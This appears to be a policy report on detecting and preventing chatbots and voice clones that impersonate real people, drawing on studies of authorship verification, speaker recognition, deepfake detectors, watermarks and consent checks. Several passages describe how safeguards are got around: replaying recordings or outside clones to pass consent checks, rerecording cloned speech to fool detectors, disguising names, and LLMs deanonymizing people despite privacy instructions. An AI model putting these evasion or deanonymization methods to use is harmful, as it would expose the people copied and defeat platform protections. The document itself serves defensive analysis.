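Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, found much the same with an older model, GPT-4o. They had it rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, using instructions that ranged from one sentence to a multi-stage plan. Six verification methods mostly rejected the imitations, and the longer instructions did not help. Gupta and Ishihara cite experiments with a more sophisticated attack, in which Alperin and colleagues (2025) fooled verification systems in up to 78% of impersonation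 attempts.

Verification software tests whether a particular person wrote a text, so the correct answer for a bot's replies is always no, even if every fan recognises the singer it imitates. Good results on that test therefore do not show that the software can detect impersonation bots. Some of the software may also be reacting to machine writing in general. Two of Zeng and Nini's six methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other humans, probably because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than real people, who repeat themselves. Signs of machine writing cannot identify impersonators on a chatbot platform, where a model writes every bot's replies.

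Software may accept an imitation for reasons that have little to do with style. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five samples from each of 400 everyday writers, along with a summary of something else that person had written. Verification software accepted about 96% of the resulting news articles and emails as the writer's, but only 50–66% of forum posts and 17–21% of blog posts. When four of the models received only the summary, the software still accepted about 94% of the news articles and 85% of the emails, so it was mostly recognising the subject matter. This suggests that persona detection should check what a bot talks about before its writing style.

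People who know the person use both kinds of clue. In *Who are you?* (2026), Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues had groups of acquaintances impersonate one another by text, and the players said they had relied on writing habits, personality and biographical facts. The researchers then built an imitation of one member of their team from ten years of messages and tested it on 20 of that person's friends and colleagues. The friends chose the real person over the imitation in 13 of 20 rounds. When the imitation competed with a friend pretending to be that person, they chose the imitation in 7 of 10 rounds. With so few rounds, neither result is statistically distinguishable from chance.

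Strangers are easier to fool than friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to make five imitations of a volunteer from a ten-year archive of the volunteer's messages. Seven friends of the volunteer and five strangers, who had only a basic profile, ranked the volunteer's real answers against the imitations. The friends put the real answer first most often, but the strangers preferred some of the imitations. Moderators are strangers to nearly everyone, so they are badly placed to judge whether a bot sounds like a particular private person. Friends could judge better, but only if they found the bot.

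A bot's opinions identify its subject even less well. *PersonaTwin* (2025) describes a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,000 people and had a language model answer surveys as each of them. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that these simulations scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, while simulations built only from demographic facts scored 0.74. A score of 1 would mean matching people's answers as well as they matched their own two weeks later. Most of the accuracy therefore came from knowing what kind of person was answering.

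Written questionnaires give similar results. The simulations in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which drew on more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, predicted answers with 72% accuracy, or 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. But Wellyanto and colleagues cite 19 studies by Peng and colleagues in which simulations built from such answers correlated weakly with the real person's responses, at 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A bot that shares Reyes's views on religion and taxes may simply resemble many women of her age and background.

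### How many impersonation bots are there?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of impersonation on character platforms. Lee and Joseph's estimate of 2.2 billion interactions with bots of real people comes closest, but it relies on names, so it misses bots that only a picture or a hidden description would identify.

Kieserman and colleagues collected many more bots, about 5.8 million, but did not count those of real people. They started from a list on Character.AI's site that lacked popular bots of real people such as Elon Musk, then added the listed creators' other bots. The collection would still miss any creator with no bot on the list. Graphika's *Character Flaws* covered only a very small part of the subject. It counted hateful and violent extremist bots, some of them copies of real mass shooters, and found no more than 50 on any platform.

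A proper measurement would need a random sample from a platform's complete list of bots. For each bot, researchers would need its name, picture, voice, several replies and all the text the model receives. Two people would separately record whether the bot depicts a real person, who it is, and whether that person is famous, private or dead. The researchers would then ask the person or their representative about permission. If 1% of bots depicted real people, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 100 of them. The sample should include additional popular bots, because 1.6% of the bots in Lee and Joseph's data received over 80% of the interactions.

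The dataset would still undercount private people, since an ordinary name gives reviewers no reason to suspect a copy. Researchers could estimate how many they were missing by making bots of consenting volunteers and checking how many the reviewers and software found. They could not make the dataset public, because it would identify people whom strangers had copied. Building it would also depend on platforms, because only they hold all the text, and they have little reason to publish a count of the impersonation bots they host.

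### A false name, no photograph and a real life story

Suppose a creator makes a bot called "Danni Kings" with no picture. Its description says she grew up above a laundromat in Baton Rouge, divorced her drummer, walked out of an awards ceremony in 2019 and wrote her biggest hit about a burning tour bus. All of this is true of Dana Reyes, and her fans would recognise her at once.

A name list would not find Reyes, even if it allowed for misspellings, because the creator has translated her surname, which is Spanish for "kings". Entity linking would also lack a real name to work from, unless the description named the drummer or the song. Face matching would not work because there is no face to match. Verification software might compare the replies with Reyes's interviews, but only if someone already suspected that the bot was imitating her, and a negative result would not rule out imitation.

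A language model with web search has a much better chance, because even a handful of facts will fit few people. Postcode, sex and date of birth together identify about 87% of Americans, according to Sweeney (2000). *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which the model receives a description without names, searches the web and compares sources until it can propose a person.

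*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) measured how well this works on 822 generated interviews about work. Each was modelled on a real person who had posted on Reddit with links to public web pages, and the names were removed. The five best of 15 set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. For the six strongest set-ups with web search, only 18–45% of all proposed names were correct, but 89–97% of those marked as high confidence were. A platform could therefore send only the confident matches to a human reviewer. The models would probably identify Reyes more often, because many of the people in this test were much less famous.

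The chatbot's creator could make the singer harder to identify by moving her childhood to Memphis and changing the drummer in her story to a bassist. When Wen and Li replaced identifying details with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy halved. Several models still found the right person by treating the contradictions as transcription errors. Novelists also borrow from real lives, so a moderation model that disregarded every difference could wrongly flag an invented singer with a similar divorce.

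The reviewer should therefore see the facts that conflict with Reyes's life as well as those that match. They could also ask the bot about something its description leaves out, such as the name of her first band. If it answers correctly without a hint, either the creator put the name in hidden text or the model has recognised her. A wrong answer would not rule out imitation, since models often invent details. Even a convincing match would not show whether Reyes had agreed to the bot, perhaps through her label.

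The same search would probably fail if a nurse's former partner made a chatbot that told her life story under the name "Danni Kings". Everyone in Wen and Li's test had public web pages, whereas most of what the partner knows about the nurse would be in private messages. The platform would take the chatbot for an invented character, even though her friends might recognise her at once.

Searching every description would also threaten the privacy of people who hadn't copied anyone. A user might write a bot about their own illness or divorce under a false name, and the platform's software could attach their real name to it. Instructing the model to protect privacy only partly solves this. In one of Wen and Li's tests, the instruction cut correct identifications from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the answers where the model left out the name, it had already found it.

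## Can software tell whose voice a synthetic voice imitates?

If a creator renames a chatbot copy of Dana Reyes "Danni Kings" but gives it her voice, software could analyse that voice. Three kinds of tool deal with synthetic voices, and people often confuse them. A synthetic-speech detector estimates whether a recording came from a machine or a person. Speaker recognition estimates whether two recordings contain the same voice. A watermark is a hidden signal that a voice generator adds to its output so that the generator's maker can recognise the recording later.

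Only speaker recognition could connect Danni Kings with Reyes, the invented Los Angeles singer whose life story the bot tells. A detector would show that the speech is synthetic, which is true of every bot that talks. A watermark would identify the software that produced the speech, which the platform already knows. Detectors also don't help against human imitators, since even a perfect one would have classified the singing in the commercials that imitated Bette Midler and Tom Waits as human.

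### How speaker recognition works

The software first converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers. Voice-cloning systems use the same kind of list to copy a voice. No single number stands for pitch or accent. Developers train the component that produces the list on recordings of thousands of people, adjusting it until recordings of the same person produce similar lists and recordings of different people produce dissimilar ones, whatever the speakers are saying.

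Next the software measures how alike two lists are, usually by cosine similarity. It multiplies the lists together number by number, adds up the products and divides by the length of each list, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared numbers:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result lies between −1 and 1. If each voice were represented by only two numbers, the voices (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96, meaning they are very similar, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0.

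Two recordings of the same person almost never score exactly 1, because the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood differ. Somebody therefore has to choose a threshold score above which the software reports a match. With any threshold, the software can make a false match, treating two people as one, or a false rejection, treating one person as two. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false rejections more common.

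Suppose that at a threshold of 0.4 a system wrongly matches 2% of pairs of recordings from different people and wrongly rejects 2% of pairs from the same person. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two kinds of mistake are equally frequent, is 2%. Researchers like this figure because it describes a system in one number, but platforms can choose a different threshold. A platform that deletes bots automatically should set a higher threshold than one that sends matches to a moderator.

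Much of the research on speaker recognition aims to reject cloned voices, as a bank must when customers log in by voice. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), which describes a research challenge on fake speech, includes a test of this ability alongside its test of detectors. Systems for this test, such as those in *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025), combine a speaker recogniser with a detector and are meant to reject even a convincing clone of Reyes. A platform looking for clones of Reyes needs software that matches them to the real voice, so it should use the recogniser without the detector.

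### Searching a gallery of voices

If Reyes complains about a bot and sends a recording of herself, the platform needs to make only one comparison. With a false match rate of 0.1%, a bot with an unrelated voice would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching hers.

If nobody has complained, the platform would have to compare each bot's voice with a gallery, a stored collection of known people's voices. Suppose the gallery holds 10,000 singers and actors. A voice that imitates none of them has a 0.999 chance of avoiding a false match with each one, and a chance of 0.999^10,000, or about 0.000045, of avoiding a false match with all of them. The chance of at least one false match is therefore about 99.995%.

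| Voices in the gallery | Chance of at least one false match | Average number of false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

If the bot did copy Reyes and the software recognised her, it would return her name with about ten wrong ones. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true. An ordinary-sounding voice will match dozens of people and an unusual one may match nobody, so some innocent voices would produce no matches, but the average would still be ten. Searching only the women in the gallery would shorten the list by less than might be expected, because women's voices are more like one another than like men's, and the false match rate among them would be higher.

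Even the one-in-a-million rate assumed earlier for faces would leave a 1% chance of a false match. The platform could get closer to that rate by raising the threshold, but it would then miss more actual copies. Clones would probably be among the first matches lost, since an imperfect copy tends to score lower than a second genuine recording.

Platforms would do better to shorten the list using other evidence. A language model given the Danni Kings biography might identify Reyes as a candidate, and the platform could then compare the bot's voice with hers alone. An innocent bot would be flagged only if it shared both her life story and her voice. A bot of the nurse would still go unnoticed, because no gallery would contain her voice.

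### Detectors in the laboratory and on the internet

A detector is useful when nobody knows where a recording came from. For example, a singer who receives a clip of herself confessing to something may need to know whether it is a clone or a forgotten interview. A detector's equal error rate is its error rate when it is set to wrongly flag the same share of real recordings as it misses of fake ones.

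On laboratory recordings, the best detectors now make very few mistakes. The ASVspoof 5 evaluation set has 680,774 recordings, about four fifths of them fake. In the 2024 challenge, the reference detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and the best entry had 2.6%. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, tested their company's detector on the same recordings and measured 0.14%. It made 521 mistakes, and its accuracy barely changed when the speech had passed through a telephone codec or a Bluetooth link. Four commercial rivals score between 0.38% and 0.79%.

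Detectors have also become more consistent across datasets. In *Speech DF Arena*, Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) tested 15 detectors on 14 speech datasets, and none was best on all of them. Resemble AI's detector had an equal error rate of 0% on one dataset and 33% on another. With a single threshold for all 14, its equal error rate was 12.4%, and the best system's was 3.0%. By July 2026, according to *Teffic-Audio* (2026), a newer Resemble detector had reached 2.1% on the *Speech DF Arena* leaderboard, and the best system about 1.5%.

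Detectors do much worse on recordings that people have posted than on laboratory recordings. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) gathered 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that users of social media and of a free checking service had flagged as suspicious. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Three freely available detectors that had scored 0.99 to 1.00 on older laboratory recordings scored 0.43, 0.53 and 0.58 on the new ones. The best commercial detector scored 0.93, with 89% accuracy.

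Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ML-ITW*, found a similar collapse in detector performance. Eleven detectors had equal error rates of 40–50% on 24,529 clips of 180 public figures from seven social platforms. The table compares some of their results with the one Selvarajan and colleagues obtained on the same clips.

| Detector | Laboratory test | Equal error rate in the laboratory | Equal error rate on ML-ITW |
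|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 1.89% | 41.85% |
| XLSR+AASIST | ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 49.40% |
| XLSR+AASIST, retrained on more realistic speech | ASVspoof 2019 | 20.79% | 27.65% |
| ARCAS 290M | ASVspoof 5 | 0.14% | 11.05% |

The retrained detector did far worse than the original in the laboratory but far better on the internet, so a laboratory ranking is a poor guide to which detector a platform should buy. Even the strongest system's error rate was about eighty times higher on the internet than in the laboratory. At its normal setting, that system caught 79% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the real clips. It caught 97% of the Spanish fakes and 23% of the Russian ones, though there were only 44 Russian fakes.

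Old training data is part of the explanation. Most free detectors were trained on ASVspoof 2019, whose fakes came from software made in 2018 or earlier, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026). On current voice clones, nine of 11 downloadable detectors were right only 48–63% of the time, and one of the nine labelled every clip as fake. Platforms also compress the clips people post, which often have background music. Chandra and colleagues found that such music lowered the accuracy of their retrained detectors by about 18 percentage points.

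The way people record a bot also affects detection. On a separate collection, Selvarajan and colleagues' detector caught 99.8% of cloned speech in its original digital form but only 57.6% after someone had played it through a loudspeaker and recorded it again. A person who documents a talking bot by holding a phone up to a laptop may therefore get a recording that a detector mistakes for real speech. Saving the audio file itself would be safer.

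The internet figures are less certain than the laboratory ones because nobody knows for sure which posted clips are fake. Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if its video was labelled as AI or if the words were clearly out of character for the speaker, and left out doubtful cases. They could still have counted a good human impressionist's clip as fake, and a detector that correctly called it human would then have been marked wrong. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a clip's source, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of being fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. This rule biases the results in favour of commercial detectors, but they adopted it because they could not otherwise distinguish a highly skilled impersonator from a machine.

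### Can people hear the difference?

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study so far, an online game with 1,768 players. They heard one clip at a time, decided whether it was real or fake, and then learned the answer. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as players of a similar game in 2021, but only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. People had become more likely to call any voice fake. Fakes from commercial voice services were the hardest to recognise, at 61.3%. The game deliberately played the more convincing fakes more often, so listeners might do better on an ordinary mixture. Müller and Choong's own software was right 94.5% of the time.

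That experiment has the same limitation as the detectors, because players judged whether a voice was real, not whose it was. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When a real speaker was paired with their clone, the median participant judged the two to be the same person in 83.3% of trials. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for clips of two different people who sounded alike. Cloned voices therefore carried most, but not all, of the speaker's identity. Some 59% of participants judged every genuine pair to be the same person, but only 27% did so for every pair that included a clone.

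Under *Waits*, however, the listeners who matter are people who know the voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, another study that used unfamiliar voices, suggests that people who know a voice well, such as partners and friends, may be harder to fool. People who know a voice only slightly may be easier to fool. If so, a nurse's colleagues might reject a clone that would convince a stranger, while someone who had heard a singer twice on the radio could easily mistake a bot's voice for hers.

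### What a watermark proves

A generator that watermarks its speech makes thousands of inaudible changes to the sound, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Software with the key can look for the pattern later. Suppose the key assigns "slightly up" or "slightly down" to each of 1,000 short stretches of a recording. In ordinary audio, about 500 stretches will agree with the key by chance, give or take 16 or so. The probability that 600 or more will agree by chance is less than one in a billion. Modern systems use neural networks to hide and find the pattern, but the reasoning is much the same. Some marks also carry a short message, such as the number of the account that made the recording.

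A watermark is good evidence that a particular tool made a recording, provided the key has stayed secret. Its absence shows very little, because the speech may have come from another company's tool or from a model that someone runs at home without adding a mark. Watermarks generally survive everyday handling such as compression, but heavier distortion can weaken them, and a determined person can sometimes defeat them. They are therefore more useful for labelling openly made synthetic speech than for catching people who want to hide its origin.

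A watermark does not show whether the person imitated gave consent. If Reyes licensed her voice to an audiobook company, a fan cloned it without asking, and both used the same generator, the two recordings would carry the same mark. If the mark also included an account number, it could lead Reyes to the fan and help her sue, but she would still need another record to show whether the fan had permission. David Greene's lawsuit is about whose voice Google's NotebookLM uses. A watermark in a NotebookLM podcast would show that Google's software made it, which Google does not dispute.

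### Where does a sound-alike begin?

Voices differ by degrees. A creator who keeps rewording a description could produce voices that score 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 against Reyes, and no single step would mark the start of imitation. A stock voice can also score highly against someone its actor has never heard of. A threshold turns these scores into a yes or no, but people set it by deciding which mistakes to tolerate, not by finding a boundary in the voices.

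The forensic estimate in Greene's case shows how easily a similarity score can look like stronger evidence than it is. According to an exhibit to his complaint, *David L. Greene v. Google LLC, and Alphabet Inc* (2026), the company he consulted ran four speaker-recognition models on his voice and the NotebookLM host's, and their similarity scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.61. The reported "confidence" of 53–60% is those scores written as percentages. Each model has its own scale, so the same score can be strong evidence from one model and weaker evidence from another.

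In the exhibit, none of the other NPR presenters scored above 0.35 against the AI hosts. Greene and a fellow presenter, A Martínez, scored 0.34 and 0.24 against each other in two tests, which gives some idea of how these models score two different men. The NotebookLM host scored clearly higher than that against Greene.

A handful of presenters is too few to show how rare such a resemblance is. If one man in 100 would score as high as Greene did, a test of five other men would include no such man 95% of the time. Even if the true figure were one in 1,000, about ten men in a group of 10,000 broadcasters and voice actors would match the host as well as Greene does. The exhibit also doesn't compare two genuine recordings of Greene, which would show how high a true match scores.

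A great many people heard the NotebookLM host, and many of them must have compared it with presenters they knew, so some were bound to hear a resemblance to somebody. Greene had the voice tested because friends had already heard a resemblance, so a high score was likely even if the resemblance was a coincidence. The testing company's chief executive nevertheless concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice.

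Software and listeners can also reach different results. Developers train speaker embeddings to disregard the words and, as far as possible, the delivery, but listeners notice both. If an impressionist captures a politician's pauses and pet phrases, listeners may instantly recognise the politician even though the software gives a low score. Greene's complaint relies heavily on cadence and mannerisms, including the filler words that make the AI hosts sound natural, and the four models probably measured little of that.

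Recognition, the test in Tennessee's law and the Beijing voice case, also depends on who is listening. A teacher's pupils might recognise a clone of her voice when nobody else could, but the similarity score would be the same whoever was listening.

A listening test would come closer to the legal question. Researchers could play unlabelled clips of the bot, Reyes and several singers with similar voices to people who know Reyes's singing, and ask whose voice is in each clip without mentioning her name. If nearly as many people named Reyes for the bot's clip as for her own, and few named her for the other singers, she would have strong evidence that the bot sounds like her in particular. The teacher could run the same test with her pupils or colleagues.

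## Can impersonation be prevented before a bot is published?

A consent check asks for proof of permission before software copies a voice or likeness. For a voice, a company can have the speaker read something aloud and compare that recording with the clip the creator uploaded. This requires only one comparison, whereas searching a gallery of voices for the one a bot has copied produces many false matches. The check can protect a nurse as well as a singer because the company does not need to know who the speaker is.

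### From a tick-box to a spoken sentence

The simplest check is a box that creators tick to promise they have permission. It doesn't verify anything, but it has some legal use. A fan who ticks it before cloning the voice of the fictional singer Dana Reyes can hardly claim later that they didn't know they needed her permission. Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the federal NO FAKES bill both make liability depend on that kind of knowledge.

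A spoken check requires evidence that the speaker consents. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, published working code for one in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). A language model writes one or two new sentences, about 20 words in total, in which the speaker agrees to the use of their voice with a named cloning model and then mentions something like the weather. The speaker reads this into a microphone. Speech-recognition software transcribes the recording, and cloning starts only if the words match. The software builds the clone from the same recording, so it copies the voice of the person who agreed. An old interview with Reyes would fail the check because she wouldn't have said those words in it.

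Many services let the creator upload a separate clip, so the fan could upload Reyes's interview and read the sentence in his own voice. Speaker recognition prevents this by comparing the voices in the two recordings.

A creator can still pass the check by using another cloning tool to say the sentence in Reyes's voice, a weakness that Hugging Face acknowledges. Someone who already has a clone may do this to get the voice onto a platform with millions of visitors. A consent check, like a bank's voice login, therefore needs software that can reject cloned speech as well as recognise the speaker. Clone detection is far from reliable, because even a strong detector often misses cloned speech played through a loudspeaker, which a creator can do by holding a phone up to the microphone.

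A speaker can also pass the check without understanding what they are agreeing to. The voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage recorded willingly but say their clients misled them about the purpose. A consent sentence that mentioned a public chatbot would have made such a misunderstanding less likely. No consent check would have helped Bette Midler, because Ula Hedwig, who imitated her for Ford, could have read the sentence in her own voice and truthfully agreed.

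### The Consumer Reports test

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published a test of voice-cloning products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, its staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings, read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions. Some companies did not reply. Consumer Reports chose the six because they handled safety differently, so the results do not show how common each check is across the industry.

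Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo (which Lehrman and Sage are suing) asked users only to tick a box or make a similar promise. Resemble AI required audio recorded live, but the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript made the speaker record a consent statement, which NBC Miami described as difficult to falsify except by cloning the voice on another service. NBC counted five products with weak safeguards because it included Resemble.

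Cloning was also cheap and nearly anonymous. Resemble charged $1 and ElevenLabs $5. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript charged nothing and required only a name and an email address to open an account, Claburn reported in The Register. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect credit-card details and verify their customers' identities. An identity document from the creator does not prove that Reyes agreed, but it would identify the person she could sue. It would also put a satirist's real name in company files that could be subpoenaed.

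ElevenLabs now describes two stronger measures. One, called Voice CAPTCHA, compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script, according to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026). The company does not specify there which kinds of clone require this check, an important omission because the 2025 testers only had to tick a box. The other measure is a list of protected voices.

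In a later test, Speechify failed to stop users from cloning other people's voices. For the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated 27 July, law students at the University of California, Los Angeles opened accounts on Speechify Studio, the company's website for making voice-overs. The site displayed a script for the speaker to read, but it accepted a pre-recorded clip with different words. Users could also skip the script by uploading a file. The students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the message of a 2024 robocall in which a fake Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the presidential primary. They also cloned the voice of someone who was not a public figure. The complaint, addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, is advocacy, but its account of the product is specific enough for Speechify to rebut.

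In September, Speechify tightened the consent checks in the interface that other companies' software uses to clone voices. Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* describes the new procedure for developers. The company issues a sentence that works once and soon expires, then transcribes a recording of it. It refuses the clone if the words are wrong or the voice differs from the one in the sample. Until 23 September, a customer could send just the speaker's name and email address. Speechify gave customers less than its usual 12 months' notice, saying that cloning without checking for consent was a safety liability. A chatbot platform that rents voices from Speechify would probably use this interface, so the change could directly affect impersonation bots. However, it does not affect existing clones, and the document does not cover the Studio website.

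Outsiders still cannot tell how many unauthorised clones these checks stop. In letters that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published in April, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many attempts at unauthorised cloning it had detected, and how many it had caught only after the clone had been made. She also wrote to Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED. ElevenLabs listed its safeguards in a statement, but the statement as quoted in Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) included no such figures. The other three companies did not immediately respond.

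### Lists of protected voices

ElevenLabs screens uploaded samples against a "No Go Voices" list of officials, candidates, celebrities and other widely recognised people. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reported that the list contained hundreds of voices. The screening works even when a creator ticks every box and gives a false name, because the software compares the voices.

A no-go list covers only the people the company thinks to add. In 2024 a British-American non-profit tried to clone the voices of eight politicians with six tools (Michigan Public, 2024). ElevenLabs blocked the three Americans and two Britons but produced voices for Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton. The company has since said that it expands the list as new election cycles begin, and its help page, *What are No-Go Voices?*, mentions work on other languages. A regional singer like Reyes might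 wait a long time to be added, and a nurse would never be added.

Longer lists, like larger galleries, also produce more false matches. At a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison, a list of 500 voices would stop about 39% of people who don't sound like anyone on it from cloning their own voice. That could be a serious loss for someone about to lose the ability to speak.

A list of forbidden uploads does not cover voices that the supplier itself offers. Speechify's paid service had a voice called "Mr. President", which the company's blog advertised as a "Barack Obama voice simulator". The Consumer Federation of America found no sign that Obama had licensed it. A voice generated from a typed description does not involve an uploaded sample either, so the supplier would also have to screen the finished voice.

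### Sora's opt-in rule

A platform can go further and refuse realistic copies of all real people who have not enrolled. The best-known attempt is Sora, OpenAI's video-generation app. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in 2025, it restricted all video uploads and uploads of images showing photorealistic people, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. People who wanted to appear could set up a "character" with their looks and voice. In *Creating with Sora safely*, OpenAI promises that only they decide who may use it and that they can withdraw access at any time.

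The upload rule had the advantage over any list of also protecting people who aren't well known, because software enforcing it only has to detect that a picture shows a realistic person, without identifying them.

The model could, however, depict famous people without any upload. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston*, OpenAI at first let celebrities opt out, so users could copy any star who had not objected. Cranston, an actor, found his face and voice in Sora videos and alerted the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. After many inappropriate videos appeared, Sam Altman announced a change to an opt-in policy. Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol* reports that OpenAI, Cranston, the union and the talent agencies then issued a joint statement committing the company to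 that policy for performers' voices and likenesses.

OpenAI protected dead people less than living performers, who had to agree before users could depict them. It paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and said that the estates of historical figures could ask it to block depictions of those figures. Users could therefore depict a dead person until somebody with authority complained.

OpenAI later loosened the rule for private people. Users could upload photographs of family and friends if they attested that everyone shown had consented, according to SecurityBrief UK. The company moderated these videos more strictly than those made with characters, and added further limits for images of children. But the evidence of consent was again the user's own word. A user could upload a former partner's photo by falsely claiming consent, although an actor's face was off limits until the actor enrolled.

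A chatbot platform could adopt Sora's original rule and allow only drawings and stock voices unless the person depicted passes a consent check. Many creators would resent this because they like photorealistic portraits of invented characters, which software cannot easily distinguish from photographs. Because the rule doesn't cover text, the platform would still need name and description checks to catch a bot that combines a cartoon picture with Reyes's name and life story, and creators already know how to evade those checks.

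### YouTube's search for faces

YouTube lets users upload videos first, then helps people find copies of themselves. According to YouTube, anyone enrolling in its likeness detection must be over 18, own or manage a channel, and submit a government identity document and a short video of their face. The system scans each new upload once for the faces of everyone enrolled and shows each person the possible matches. That person can ask for removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright complaint or leave the video up. YouTube may refuse to remove a video, for instance if it considers it parody.

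Software alone cannot determine whether the enrolled person gave permission, so this arrangement lets her see each match before anyone removes anything. However, she has to do the checking herself, and some of the results are real footage of her. YouTube's scan also misses anything uploaded before she enrolled, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*. It does not yet cover voices, although YouTube has said it is working to add them in 2026.

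The main difference is that Sora's opt-in rule protects people even if they do nothing, at least on paper, while YouTube requires them to find the copy and report it themselves.

A chatbot platform could run a search like YouTube's before publication and hold back any bot whose picture matched an enrolled face until the enrolled person had responded. Few bots copy anyone enrolled, so most creators would notice no delay.

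### What registration costs the people it protects

Registers tend to start with famous people. Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* reports that YouTube opened its tool first to established creators, then to a pilot group of officials, journalists and political candidates, then to Hollywood celebrities, and only in May 2026 to adults in general. Celebrities did not need a YouTube account, but ordinary people still need a channel to qualify.

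Enrolling also requires giving a company the data needed to make a copy. YouTube stores the person's legal name and a template of their face for up to three years after they last signed in, unless they withdraw. It says it will not train Google's generative models on this data without consent. Creators disliked having to hand over identity documents, according to TechRadar's *YouTube is rolling out its industry-first likeness detection tool*. Reyes would have to repeat the process on every platform that kept its own register, and each register would be another place the data could leak from.

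A company that holds a register of faces and voices could also go bankrupt. When Character.AI did, 40 attorneys general raised concerns about the private conversations it held and warned that a buyer could reverse its recent restrictions on minors (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). A register would raise the same privacy concern, and people cannot change their faces after a leak as they can a password.

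These checks protect children poorly. YouTube does not let them enrol, although a classmate who has photographs of a teenager can easily copy them. ElevenLabs forbids users to clone a minor's voice, but a spoken check shows only that the voices match. A 13-year-old could pass it without being able to give valid consent, and software would have to guess the speaker's age. If a parent enrolled the child instead, the platform would need proof of parenthood, and separated parents might disagree.

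A dead person cannot record a selfie video, so someone else has to act for them. King has an established estate, but the parents of Jennifer Crecente, who was murdered at 18, or of Sewell Setzer, who died at 14, would have to prove their authority to a moderator who may not know which state's law applies. Platforms could reasonably ask for less proof from a relative who wants to block a bot than from one who wants to license it. The real family can restore a bot that a false relative had blocked, but a licence from a false relative would let strangers start talking to a copy of the dead person.

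### Models that people run themselves

All these checks depend on a company controlling access to the software. Anyone can run Alibaba's Qwen voice-cloning models or the character program SillyTavern at home. Developers can build a consent check into downloadable software, and Hugging Face invites them to copy its code for one, but whoever runs the program can edit the code to remove the check.

Platform checks are still useful even though people can make bots with software at home. The bots of real people that Lee and Joseph counted were all on one site, where strangers could find them by searching for a name. A fan who wants an audience for a Reyes bot needs a site like that, or at least a web host. Most fans will not learn to run a speech model themselves if a platform refuses their bot, so even an imperfect check would probably stop many of them.

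Checks before publication would do little for a nurse whose former partner has her voice messages and years of her texts. He can train a small model on her texts, clone her voice and talk to the result at home, where no platform will ask for her permission. The NO FAKES bill would not cover such private use, and she may never find out that the copy exists.

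## Can a platform enforce its rules across millions of bots?

Platforms that host chatbots generally forbid at least some copies of real people, but the rules are often unclear about which ones, and users make them anyway. Enforcement relies heavily on complaints from the people copied. Software that checked every bot could easily flag more permitted bots than forbidden ones.

### What the rules forbid

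Character.AI tells users not to pose as other people, famous or not. It also forbids them to use a person's name, looks or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies, records this wording as of May 2026 in *Impersonation Prohibition* and found the same text in October.

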